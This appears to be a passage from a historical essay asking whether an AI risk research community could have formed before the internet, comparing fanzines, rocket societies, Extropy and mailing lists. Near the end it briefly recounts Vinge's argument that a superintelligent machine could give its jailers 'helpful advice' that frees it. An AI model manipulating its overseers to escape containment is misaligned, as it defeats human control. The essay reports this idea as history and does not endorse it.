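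The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because each tie between the fields counts once in the overall total but counts against both fields when they are measured separately. For example, if there are 100 ties between safety researchers, 77 between ethics researchers and 36 across the divide, then 177 of the 213 ties (83 per cent) stay within a field. The share is 100 out of 136 for safety (74 per cent) and 77 out of 113 for ethics (68 per cent). If people in two groups of about equal size chose partners at random, about half of all ties would stay within a group.

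The few links between fields also depended on a small number of people and papers. Roytburg and Miller report that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of these links. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of ties within a field rose to 90.7 per cent.

The size of the gap depends partly on how one sorts the authors. Roytburg and Miller used 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and counted an author as mixed if their papers matched at least one keyword from each list. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed. My example above works without any mixed authors, which suggests that the percentages either exclude them or assign them to a side.

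Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give a different picture of the safety literature because they looked in academic databases. They searched two in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. The most common concern was noise and outliers in data, which has little to do with superintelligence. The least common of their eight categories was "undesirable behaviour", which included the 2015 paper on corrigibility. Their search terms included "robust", which favours work on noisy data, and they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they say a full analysis would need to include. Their review therefore can't show how large the old network's share of the field is, but it shows that many people now work on AI safety without drawing on that network's main worry.

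A third study, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), concerns criticism rather than separation. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of rigour. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. One person coded all the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. The pilot included no papers from other parts of AI, so it does not show that alignment researchers check each other's work less than other AI researchers do.

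These results do not show that an insular community on the mailing lists produced an insular field. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but their data begin in 2020 and cover co-authors at conferences, whereas the early writers mostly argued by email and seldom wrote papers together. Much of what Roytburg and Miller call AI ethics hardly existed as a field before 2012, so the early writers could not have been cut off from it. The two fields could also have separated later, for instance because they had different funders, employers and conferences.

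The nearest equivalent in the early years was machine ethics, whose researchers and SL4's subscribers took little notice of each other. Someone could test how separate the two groups were by searching the list archives for early machine ethics researchers' names, their work and any replies they received. This would find contact that co-authorship records miss, including contact between people who disagreed too much to write a paper together.

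## Fanzines, spaceflight societies and print transhumanism

Amateurs were forming networks by post about sixty years before the Extropians list began, and many of them met through science fiction magazines. In 1926 the American publisher Hugo Gernsback launched *Amazing Stories*, which printed readers' letters with their full addresses. Readers could then write directly to each other and correspond for years.

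Some of these correspondents formed clubs. In 1930 the Science Correspondence Club published *The Comet*, usually considered the first fanzine (a magazine that enthusiasts make and circulate themselves). Fanzine editors swapped copies and printed one another's addresses, so a newcomer who found one fanzine soon heard of others.

*Prelude to the Space Age* (Winter, 1983) describes how a letter column helped start a national society. In April 1931 another Gernsback magazine, *Wonder Stories*, printed an appeal for members from the American Interplanetary Society. Philip Cleator, a young structural engineer living near Liverpool, saw it and wrote to the society's secretary, who replied that he hoped Britain would soon have its own society. In September 1933 Cleator appealed for members in the *Liverpool Echo* and got almost no response. Then a reporter put the story on the front page of the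 *Daily Express*, and many people wrote in. The British Interplanetary Society began that October and had about 15 members by the end of the year.

### One mailing cycle

Amateur press associations gave fanzine writers a cheaper way to reach a group. The best-known in science fiction, the Fantasy Amateur Press Association (FAPA), started in 1937 and sent out a bundle of members' magazines every three months. Each cycle had four steps:

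1. A member writes a small magazine and makes a copy for everyone in the association.
2. The member posts all the copies to the official editor before the deadline.
3. The editor sorts the magazines into identical bundles and posts one to each member.
4. Members read the bundle and comment on it in the magazines they make for the next deadline.

An answer in FAPA therefore took three months to appear. Two SL4 subscribers once exchanged seven messages in about 26 hours, but the same exchange would have taken eighteen months in FAPA. Impatient members could write to each other privately, though other members would then miss the argument.

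FAPA admitted 50 members at first and later 65, and anyone else had to join a waiting list. The limit made sense because everyone had to make another copy for each new member. A hectograph, the cheap gelatine duplicator that many fans used, produced only about 50 readable copies from one original.

Members also had to contribute at least eight pages a year or lose their places, whereas few subscribers to Extropians wrote regularly. FAPA's size falls within the range Price gave for an invisible college, and its members exchanged plenty of informal criticism. But they wrote about whatever they liked, so FAPA had no shared problem and fails the first of the seven tests.

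### The German society and its journal

The spaceflight societies did have a shared problem, which was how to leave the Earth. Their leaders began discussing it by letter before they had a society. In March 1925 Max Valier, an Austrian who lectured on space travel, wrote to several other enthusiasts that a formal association would be premature. He preferred an "intellectual ring", which he thought would work better the less outsiders noticed it. This closely fits Price's idea of an invisible college.

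The ring's members did not stay friendly for long. When some of them founded a society in Vienna in 1926, they did not invite Hermann Oberth, whose 1923 book had done more than any other to start the movement. Oberth did not want to write to them first.

The German society, the Verein für Raumschiffahrt, was more successful. At least nine men and one woman founded it in a Breslau tavern on 5 July 1927, among them two clergymen and a chemical engineering student. The local court at first refused to register the name, objecting that German had no such word as *Raumschiffahrt* (space travel). It accepted the name after the founders agreed to define the word in their articles of association.

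The society's journal, *Die Rakete* ("The Rocket"), reached people across Germany and abroad. Membership rose to 500 within a year, 870 by September 1929 and over 1,000 soon afterwards. Only about a fifth of the early members were engineers. Anyone who recruited three people received a signed photograph of Valier, and anyone who recruited ten received a signed copy of his book. The society also planned to give its best recruiter a large cash prize once it had 10,000 members.

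In 1929 its leaders had to choose between paying for the journal and paying for experiments, and they chose experiments. Cleator later wrote that the society immediately lost over 600 members as a result. Members in Berlin could watch the rockets or help to build them, but for those elsewhere the journal was their only real link to the society. This is good evidence that print held the wider network together, although the Depression was also beginning and some members could no longer afford the dues.

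From September 1930, the few who remained active rented a disused ammunition store on the edge of Berlin, where unemployed craftsmen lived rent-free and worked on the rockets. By May 1932 they had made 87 flights and more than 270 ground tests.

Wernher von Braun was one of them. Winter writes that he joined Oberth's team in 1930, aged 18, while the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission dates his involvement to as early as 1929. The earlier date is plausible because the journal's donor lists include a von Braun, although this could have been a relative. If it was him, he donated to the society before he worked on its rockets, much as many LessWrong readers spent years on the site before they did any research.

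The society's end was less dignified. In January 1933 Rudolf Nebel, who ran the rocket field, agreed to launch a man from Magdeburg for 25,000 marks, a flight the project's local promoter hoped would prove that people live on the inside of a hollow Earth. The society expelled Nebel, partly because of the scientific disgrace, but he kept control of the field. He never built the manned rocket, and the best of the smaller ones crashed about 300 metres from its launcher. According to daviddarling.info's *Verein für Raumschiffahrt*, the society could not pay its bills, and in January 1934 the military turned the field back into an ammunition dump.

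### Letters between the societies

The American Interplanetary Society began in a New York apartment in April 1930. Nine of its twelve founders wrote science fiction or worked for Gernsback. By 1932 it had members in 21 states and nine foreign countries.

Its leaders, like those of the other societies, kept in touch much as Price's scientists did. Edward Pendray, one of the American founders, visited the Berlin rocket field in 1931, and Cleator went in January 1934. Cleator's host, the writer Willy Ley, put him in touch with experimenters around the world, many of whom joined the British society. When Ley left Germany a year later, he stayed with a friend of Cleator's and then with Pendray. Pendray and Cleator corresponded for decades but did not meet until the early 1970s.

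Despite these contacts, enthusiasts still missed important work. In the early 1930s, groups in the Soviet Union, the United States and Switzerland all spun animals in centrifuges to see how much acceleration a space traveller might survive. Winter reports that the Americans did not know of the other experiments, which he blames on a lack of published results and international scientific exchange. Yet Nikolai Rynin, who had helped run the Soviet tests in 1930, was a member of the American society by 1932. A shared journal might have helped. Pendray proposed one for the American, British and Cleveland societies, but they had dropped the idea by February 1935 because the British could not afford their share of £50 a year.

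The Americans and the British also disagreed about how to look respectable. In 1934 the Americans renamed themselves the American Rocket Society because they believed the word "interplanetary" "repelled" many people. They denied that they were giving up on space travel, but afterwards they said little about it and concentrated on engines. A British member urged his society to do the same. Cleator refused, arguing that people would take the change as an admission that space travel was only fiction.

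Engines were a suitable project for the Americans because they could test them. James Wyld, a physics student who had got the idea of spaceflight from a book by the society's first president, designed an engine that circulated its fuel around the combustion chamber to cool it. In 1941 he and three other members founded a company to develop the engine, and the company later built the engine that powered the first aeroplane to break the sound barrier.

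The British had no such outlet, because the government held that an 1875 explosives law also covered liquid-fuel rockets. They had a research fund of £5 and spent the late 1930s designing a moon ship on paper. Arthur C. Clarke, the future novelist, became treasurer of the London branch at 19. He had discovered spaceflight through the same book as Wyld.

### Bainbridge and the armies

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976) that a social movement, rather than ordinary military or commercial demand, brought about spaceflight. Enthusiasts could not pay for large rockets, so they took what he called a "military detour", persuading armies to fund weapons that would also advance spaceflight. In his account, von Braun and his colleagues used the German army at least as much as it used them.

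Von Braun's career partly fits. He went to work for the army in late 1932, before Hitler took power, when he could still have stayed with the society. He later led the team that built the V-2, the first large liquid-fuel rocket, and then became prominent in the American space programme. But the army already had a rocket programme, so he hardly had to persuade it to pursue rocketry, and he accepted its offer at once.

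Other members had less choice, so it is hard to describe them as manipulating their employer. According to daviddarling.info, the Nazis banned rocket experiments outside the military, so those who wanted to continue had to do so for the army.

The societies' influence also varied by country. *Making Spaceflight Modern* (Siddiqi, 2007) describes a vast network of Soviet amateurs in the 1920s who helped separate the idea of space travel from myth and superstition. Sergei Korolev, later the leading Soviet rocket designer, got his first training in rocketry as a leader of one of the early groups. In California, by contrast, Frank Malina followed the American society's work but helped start a separate professional team in 1936.

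Winter thought the societies' greatest contribution was to create a generation ready to accept spaceflight. That is hard to test, whereas the careers of von Braun, Korolev and Wyld are well documented. The societies clearly trained people who later mattered, but armies might still have built large rockets if the amateurs had never met.

### Cryonics, space colonies and nanotechnology

Print transhumanism began with a book too. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, proposed freezing people at death in the hope that future doctors could revive them. His readers formed cryonics societies, which kept in touch through newsletters.

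By 1994 the cryonics organisation Alcor was sending its members a quarterly magazine, *Cryonics*, and a newsletter in the other eight months of the year. Non-members could subscribe to the newsletter for $20 a year. The magazine also reported experiments, including one in 1984 in which Alcor's researchers replaced a dog's blood with a chemical solution and kept the animal just above freezing for an hour. They then revived the dog, which recovered fully.

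Readers used the magazine *Cryonics* to correct each other. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, had proposed repairing a frozen brain molecule by molecule. Thomas Donaldson objected in one issue that a repair machine might have to choose among more arrangements of molecules than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the next issue, a reader, Tad Hogg, replied that the machine could start from the damaged tissue and keep making small changes that seemed to bring it closer to a working brain, without trying every arrangement.

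Hogg added that such searches are usually hard only when the number of constraints is moderate. A number puzzle with few squares filled in has many solutions, and one that is nearly complete leaves little room for error, so both are easier than some of the puzzles in between. He thought it would be surprising if brain repair were one of the rare hard cases. But he also said someone would first have to work out what counted as an adequate repair, which is arguably the harder problem.

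This looks like cumulative work, with a proposal, an objection and a reply. Hogg also cited a paper Merkle had given at the first Extropian conference. A step that might have taken an afternoon on a mailing list took three months in print, but Hogg's letter included nine references, and few emails include that many.

Other groups formed around space settlement and nanotechnology. Keith and Carolyn Henson founded the L5 Society in 1975 to promote the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plan for colonies in orbit. The society's newsletter, *L5 News*, linked its local chapters. One active member, Eric Drexler, founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson in 1986. Its newsletter, *Foresight Update*, reported progress in nanotechnology.

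The writer FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, helped popularise the word "transhuman". According to *The Subculture*, a book chapter about the early Extropians, he was also the third founding member of the Extropy Institute.

### *Extropy* in print

In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy*, which brought several of these groups together. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user who tracked down most of the old issues, gives its early subtitle as "Vaccine For Future Shock". Extropians were therefore using the phrase "future shock", from which SL4 took its name, a decade before Yudkowsky published his scale.

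According to *The Subculture*, *Extropy*'s readers included chemists, neurosurgeons and rocket engineers, and the community had grown to a couple of hundred people by about 1990. The chapter also wrongly names the physicist Richard Feynman as a subscriber. He died in February 1988, and the first issue came out that autumn. The magazine reviewed two books about him, which may have caused the error.

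Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists the contents of every issue of the magazine but the first. Keith Henson co-wrote articles for the second and seventh issues, including one on how to "sell" cryonics. Merkle wrote about copying minds into computers, and Drexler contributed forecasts. Three issues had a column of newly coined words. Some members also made up new names for themselves, and Max More signed his first articles Max T. O'Connor.

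The list also shows which later writers on AI risk had been part of the print community. Hanson, Finney and McCluskey, three of the five former Extropians who helped start Overcoming Bias, had written for *Extropy*. The other two, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, joined the mailing list when the magazine was almost finished, so they had little chance to write for it and never did.

Hanson used *Extropy* to develop ideas that he kept for decades. The eighth issue included his article on betting markets, and the thirteenth included "If Uploads Come First", about an economy of copied minds. He was still defending a version of that scenario against Yudkowsky in 2008.

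The magazine appeared about twice a year, with 17 issues between 1988 and 1996, so a published reply usually took around six months. One issue from 1993 had 47 pages, according to Neural's archive entry *Extropy n.2*. In November 1996 More said that he and the art director, Natasha Vita-More, were the entire in-house production team. A few months later he announced that the eighteenth issue would appear on the web in July 1997. By June 2001 a subscriber was complaining that the site had apparently carried no new article for over a year. Moving online eliminated printing costs, but someone still had to commission and edit the articles.

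The table compares the results of these efforts.

| Group | Size | Terms it used or spread | Notable members | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAPA | 50, later 65 members | Fan slang | Donald Wollheim, later a publisher | FAPA, which outlived its founders |
| German rocket society | Over 1,000 at its peak | *Raumschiffahrt* | Wernher von Braun | Nothing of the society itself |
| American Rocket Society | Over 20,000 by 1963 | "Astronautics", its journal's title | James Wyld | A merged professional institute |
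| British Interplanetary Society | About 15 at the end of 1933 | "Interplanetary", which it refused to drop | Arthur C. Clarke | The society, which still exists |
| L5 Society | Chapters in many places | "L5" itself | Eric Drexler | The National Space Society, after a merger |
| Foresight Institute | A newsletter readership | "Nanotechnology" | Ralph Merkle | The institute |
| *Extropy* | 50 copies, later about 4,000 | "Extropy" and "transhumanism" | Robin Hanson, Hal Finney | The mailing list and, until the 2000s, the institute |

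Every group had its own vocabulary, so shared terms are a poor way to tell a strong network from a weak one. Membership size does not predict survival. The German society had far more members than the British one but lost its journal, its money and finally its freedom to experiment.

### Dangerous machines in print

Science fiction fans had been reading about dangerous machines all along, including in Williamson's story of robots that serve people too well. They had letter columns, fanzines and FAPA for discussing how to prevent such a disaster, but none of the groups described here formed to work on the problem.

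*Extropy* is the most likely place to find an early warning, because its contributors expected intelligent machines and knew some of the science. Of the roughly 175 titles that Reboil lists, about 20 plainly concern AI, neural networks, robots or copying minds into computers. They include Simon Levy's seven-part series on neurocomputing, which ran from the fourth issue to the thirteenth. None of the titles mentions a danger from intelligent machines.

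The closest is the twelfth issue's forum on "Nanarchy", meaning automated police and defence systems. Its contributors included Hanson, Finney, Drexler and Nick Szabo. It is unclear from the title whether any of them asked what would happen if such systems made mistakes or started enforcing the wrong rules.

Titles such as "Pigs in Cyberspace" are weak evidence of what the articles contained, but they do show how the editors presented their subject. *Extropy* published two articles by Julian Simon, an economist who thought that fears about population and resources were exaggerated, and a review of his books under the heading "Economist Against the Apocalyptics". In his 1997 notice about the institute, More likewise named the development of AI as one of its goals and did not mention the risks.

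Many people in the print transhumanist community knew Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) well, and it warned that both thinking machines and self-copying ones could threaten life on Earth. Peter McCluskey reviewed a physics book for the eleventh issue of *Extropy*, but he raised his own worry about AI on the mailing list, where he needed only a few paragraphs rather than an article and did not have to wait for the next issue.

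## Whether the community could have formed before the internet

McCluskey's worry about AI would have fitted on a page of *Extropy*. Whether a community could have formed around such worries without email is a harder question, and it has three possible answers:

- *Impossible*: no AI risk community could have formed before the internet.
- *Smaller and slower*: one could have formed through print and post, with fewer people and over more years.
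- *Little difference*: much the same community would have formed at about the same time.

There is no clear example of a lasting group devoted to AI risk before the 1990s. That absence is consistent with such a group having been impossible, merely unlikely, or never seriously attempted.

### The argument for impossibility

The case for impossibility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who wanted to work on AI risk were rare and lived far apart.
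2. Magazines, letters and meetings could not bring enough of them together.
3. No university, company or professional society would do it for them.
4. Therefore no community could form until the internet connected them.

The first premise is mostly true. The timeline by lukeprog has only thirteen dated entries between 1863 and 1993, and three of them are for I. J. Good. Others are for the novelist Samuel Butler, who wanted people to destroy every machine, and Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control eventually. The timeline lists new ideas, not everyone who cared about them, so it understates how many people were interested. Some of the people listed also knew each other, since Good had worked with Turing during the Second World War.

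### How many people a channel reaches

To test the second premise, suppose that one person in 100,000 cares enough about AI risk to want to work on it. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, so about 2,500 would have qualified. That is far more than the hundred or so in one of Price's invisible colleges, but they would have been hard to find.

The table multiplies the readership of three channels by different shares of interested readers. *Extropy*'s print run and LessWrong's recent yearly readership are estimates by people who ran the magazine and the site. The third channel, a professional magazine, is hypothetical.

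| Channel | Readers | If 1 in 100,000 cares | If 1 in 10,000 cares | If 1 in 100 cares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Extropy* in print | 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 40 |
| A professional magazine | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| LessWrong in a year | 3 million | 30 | 300 | 30,000 |

If one person in 100,000 is interested, a professional magazine with 100,000 readers has one interested reader on average. An argument takes at least two people, and if interested readers turn up at random, the chance that the magazine has two or more is about 26 per cent. Most readers never write in. If one in ten interested readers did, recruiting 100 participants would take an audience of 100 million.

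This seems to suggest that the community could not have formed before the internet, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed share, which nobody has measured. A magazine's readers are not a random sample of the public, so an editor who attracts the right ones can reach as many interested people as an editor with a thousand times the circulation. If one in 100 of *Extropy*'s readers cared about AI risk, the magazine reached 40 such people. At that rate, an audience of 100,000 would supply 100 recruits even if only one interested reader in ten responded.

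Science fiction fans and spaceflight enthusiasts found each other this way, so the second premise is false as a general claim about amateurs. It could still hold for AI risk if even the readers of *Extropy* cared very little about the subject, and the magazine's titles give some reason to think they did not care much.

Besides its size, the web had the advantage of reaching new people each year. If one person in 100,000 cares about AI risk, a magazine with 100,000 readers may reach only one or two such people in ten years, because its readers are mostly the same every year. A web page that 100,000 new people find each year would reach about ten in that time.

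### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener had almost everything described as missing in the third premise. He was a mathematics professor at MIT and had been well known since his book *Cybernetics*, about control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of automation at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and its journal, *Science*, published a version of the lecture in May 1960.

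In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with programs that learned to play draughts. Such a program recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors like mobility and captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer. Wiener argued that a learning machine might work so fast that people would understand its strategy only after it had finished, when it was too late to switch it off. If a factory's program maximised the output of bottles, the owner might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might pursue a win on points even if that meant losing the country.

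Norbert Wiener concluded in 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Yudkowsky and Bostrom were arguing about the same problem almost forty years later.

Good also had audiences. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, lists his addresses as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes his note that the paper came from talks at a conference in Los Angeles in 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in 1963. But Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A reader persuaded by this would have worked on building AI rather than on studying its dangers.

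In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) called for an association to deal with the dangers. The paper appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few computer scientists were likely to see it, and no association seems to have followed.

Other institutions also provided some platform for the subject. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) records that the main international AI conference that year held three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article for the magazine of the American AI researchers' association, de Garis (1989) predicted that whether people or machines should be the dominant species would be the main political question of the next century, and pleaded for a world conference on it. So the third premise is false if it means that no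 institution would provide a platform, but nearly true if it means that none would pay people to work on AI risk for years.

### Why no community followed

Poor communication could still explain why no community formed around Wiener and Good. A reader of *Science* could write to Wiener, but had no easy way to find other readers who agreed. *Amazing Stories* had solved this problem in the 1920s by printing its correspondents' addresses, and a mailing list solves it automatically. Wiener's large audience therefore doesn't prove that communication was adequate.

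Cybernetics gathered a following of engineers, biologists and social scientists, who exchanged ideas through books and small conferences. If Norbert Wiener's admirers could organise around the rest of his work, they could probably have organised around his warning about machines too.

A better explanation is that the people best placed to join were not persuaded. Arthur Samuel had written IBM's draughts program, Wiener's chief example of a machine that outplays its maker. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and did not live to see that his fears were largely unjustified. Samuel contrasted this with a calmer 1952 paper, but Wiener had been alarmed before that. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an early essay Wiener wrote for the *New York Times*,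 warning that people could be "arrogant and die". The editor rejected two drafts and asked for a copy of the first so that he could combine them, but Wiener declined.

Editors could therefore block a warning. Wiener eventually got past them, but he left readers with nothing to do next. He ended his *Science* article by urging scientists to use their imagination about where new techniques might lead, which is sound advice but hard to build a research area on. Good at least proposed an organisation, though he apparently left it to others to start.

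### What else had changed by the 1990s

Several other things changed between Good's proposal and the first mailing lists, and each could explain part of what people now credit to the internet.

Computers got much faster. In 1960 some of Wiener's friends expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and by 1981 Samuel was looking forward to chips with a million circuit elements. Faster machines must have made superintelligence easier to believe in. But in 1970 Good already expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, so slow computers had not stopped everyone from taking the idea seriously, though they may have stopped his readers.

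Books also prepared an audience. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* came out in 1986 and Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec admitted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but thought people had little choice but to hurry. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable civilisation would have a better chance of surviving it. Readers could come away frightened or, like the Extropians, impatient. Publishers would have printed both books without the internet, so the books are probably the best evidence for the view that the internet made little difference.

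Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity did more to define the problem, arguing that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. Vinge reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually find "helpful advice" to give them that also set the prisoner free. The essay could reach readers without a mailing list, but the Extropians list let Finney and colleagues question Vinge without waiting months for each reply to appear in print.

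Technology wealth is a weaker rival explanation because it came too late to account for the community's existence. It does help to explain why the community later had institutes.

That leaves a few unusually persistent writers. Good's three entries in the timeline are spread over 23 years, during which he also had a career in statistics. Yudkowsky posted every day at his busiest, and might have run a newsletter if he had been born thirty years earlier. Arthur C. Clarke was just as keen at 19, but he had a spaceflight society to join. Without the Extropians list, Yudkowsky would have had to find the Extropians, then find those who wanted to argue about AI as often as he did.

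These causes are hard to separate because they appeared at about the same time. According to lukeprog, interest in AI risk grew and new ideas came faster after 1993, the year of Vinge's essay and about when the web began to reach the public.

### Usenet and bulletin boards

The internet was also a less sharp break than the phrase "before the internet" suggests. Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that computers copied to one another, started in 1979, and its users were mostly at universities and technology companies. A bulletin board was a single computer that people dialled with a modem, usually in their own area because long-distance calls were expensive. On both, readers could answer one another in public within hours or days.

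Usenet sorted its readers by subject, and could do so even for very narrow subjects. An astronomer who circulated part of Reid (1993), *USENET Readership report for Jun 93*, was amazed that as many as 0.7 per cent of Usenet readers subscribed to a group about a file format for astronomical images. Many of them may seldom have opened it, but the figure shows how far an online audience could differ from the general public.

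In the 1980s, AI researchers had a mailing list called AIList. Under its rules, readers were to treat contributions as "unrefereed working papers", much like the drafts that Price's scientists sent each other. People who knew the subject could discuss it there quickly and informally, years before Extropians opened. Nothing from AIList appears in lukeprog's timeline, and no AI risk group seems to have grown out of it.

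This suggests that the tools alone were not enough. Searching the old digests for arguments like Wiener's could strengthen the evidence. If subscribers raised the danger and everyone ignored it, the obstacle was a lack of interest. But the moderator reserved the right to refuse anything he judged irrelevant or pointless, and if he kept such messages out, the list was a poor test of whether the tools were enough.

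### Lists that failed, and one that didn't

Extropians and SL4 are famous because they lasted long enough to have an influence. To judge what mailing lists do for a subject, one also has to count the lists that had none. *Community Effort in Online Groups* (Butler, Sproull and colleagues, 2002) cites a random sample of lists from 1997, of which 16 per cent were defunct. A third of the rest carried no messages in 130 days, so only about 56 of every 100 lists were active.

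The lists in that study lost 22 per cent of their members each year and gained about twice as many. At those rates, a list of 100 people would grow to about 122 in a year, or shrink to 78 if nobody attracted newcomers. Butler and his colleagues point out that somebody has to attract them, maintain the software, settle quarrels and write messages worth reading.

In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, Tim May (1996) thought the number of active people mattered most. He compared a successful list to a crowded bar and a failed one to a nearly empty bar with a few drunks. He argued that filtering a noisy list was much easier than bringing a quiet one up to "critical mass". He made an exception for working groups with a specific project, which could be useful with very little traffic.

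The Extropians list nearly went silent. For most of 1993 it had been busier than the cypherpunks list, where May and others discussed using cryptography to protect privacy. In January 1996 May was hearing that Extropians had less than one message a day. This was hearsay, but if true, the list had stayed quiet for months after the institute dropped its fee. It ran on the same software then as it did later, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued there.

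The cypherpunks' list is a good comparison because the two lists shared members and tools. According to cryptoanarchy.wiki's *What is the Cypherpunks Mailing List?*, it had 700 subscribers by 1994 and an estimated 2,000 in 1997. Email kept the discussion going, but print and in-person meetings helped bring the members together. *The Mailing List*, a book chapter about the group, credits a *Wired* cover story of May 1993 with bringing in hundreds of subscribers, and the founders had met in person before they started the list.

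Even so, May reported that most attempts to start specialised lists for cypherpunks had failed, with the exception of one for people who ran anonymous mail services. Similar people with identical tools had produced a thriving list and several failed ones, so cheap email cannot explain the difference. The cypherpunk example can't show whether the AI risk community needed the internet to form, though, because the cypherpunks' subject, privacy on computer networks, would hardly have existed without the networks.

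### The most likely alternative

Fairly strong evidence suggests that the community could have formed before the internet. Amateurs had built lasting networks by post, and *Extropy* had helped to gather a couple of hundred transhumanists before its mailing list opened. If one in twenty of them had wanted to work on AI risk, there would have been about ten people, enough for a newsletter and some long correspondence. This isn't proof, because none of those print networks took up AI risk.

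The books, the faster computers and Vinge's essay would have appeared without the internet, so the view that it made little difference is harder to dismiss. But anyone who holds that view has to explain how Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came in through the free list, would have entered the conversation. By private letter, they could have exchanged arguments in weeks rather than months, but only if they had known of each other, and nobody else could have joined in.

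Without the internet, the community would therefore most likely have been smaller and slower to develop, though the evidence for this is only moderate. That evidence comes from the histories of other subjects and the careers of a few people, and the claim can't be tested directly. The length of the delay is unknown. If a persistent organiser had come along soon after *Engines of Creation*, a small society might even have started earlier than SL4 did, and then grown much more slowly.
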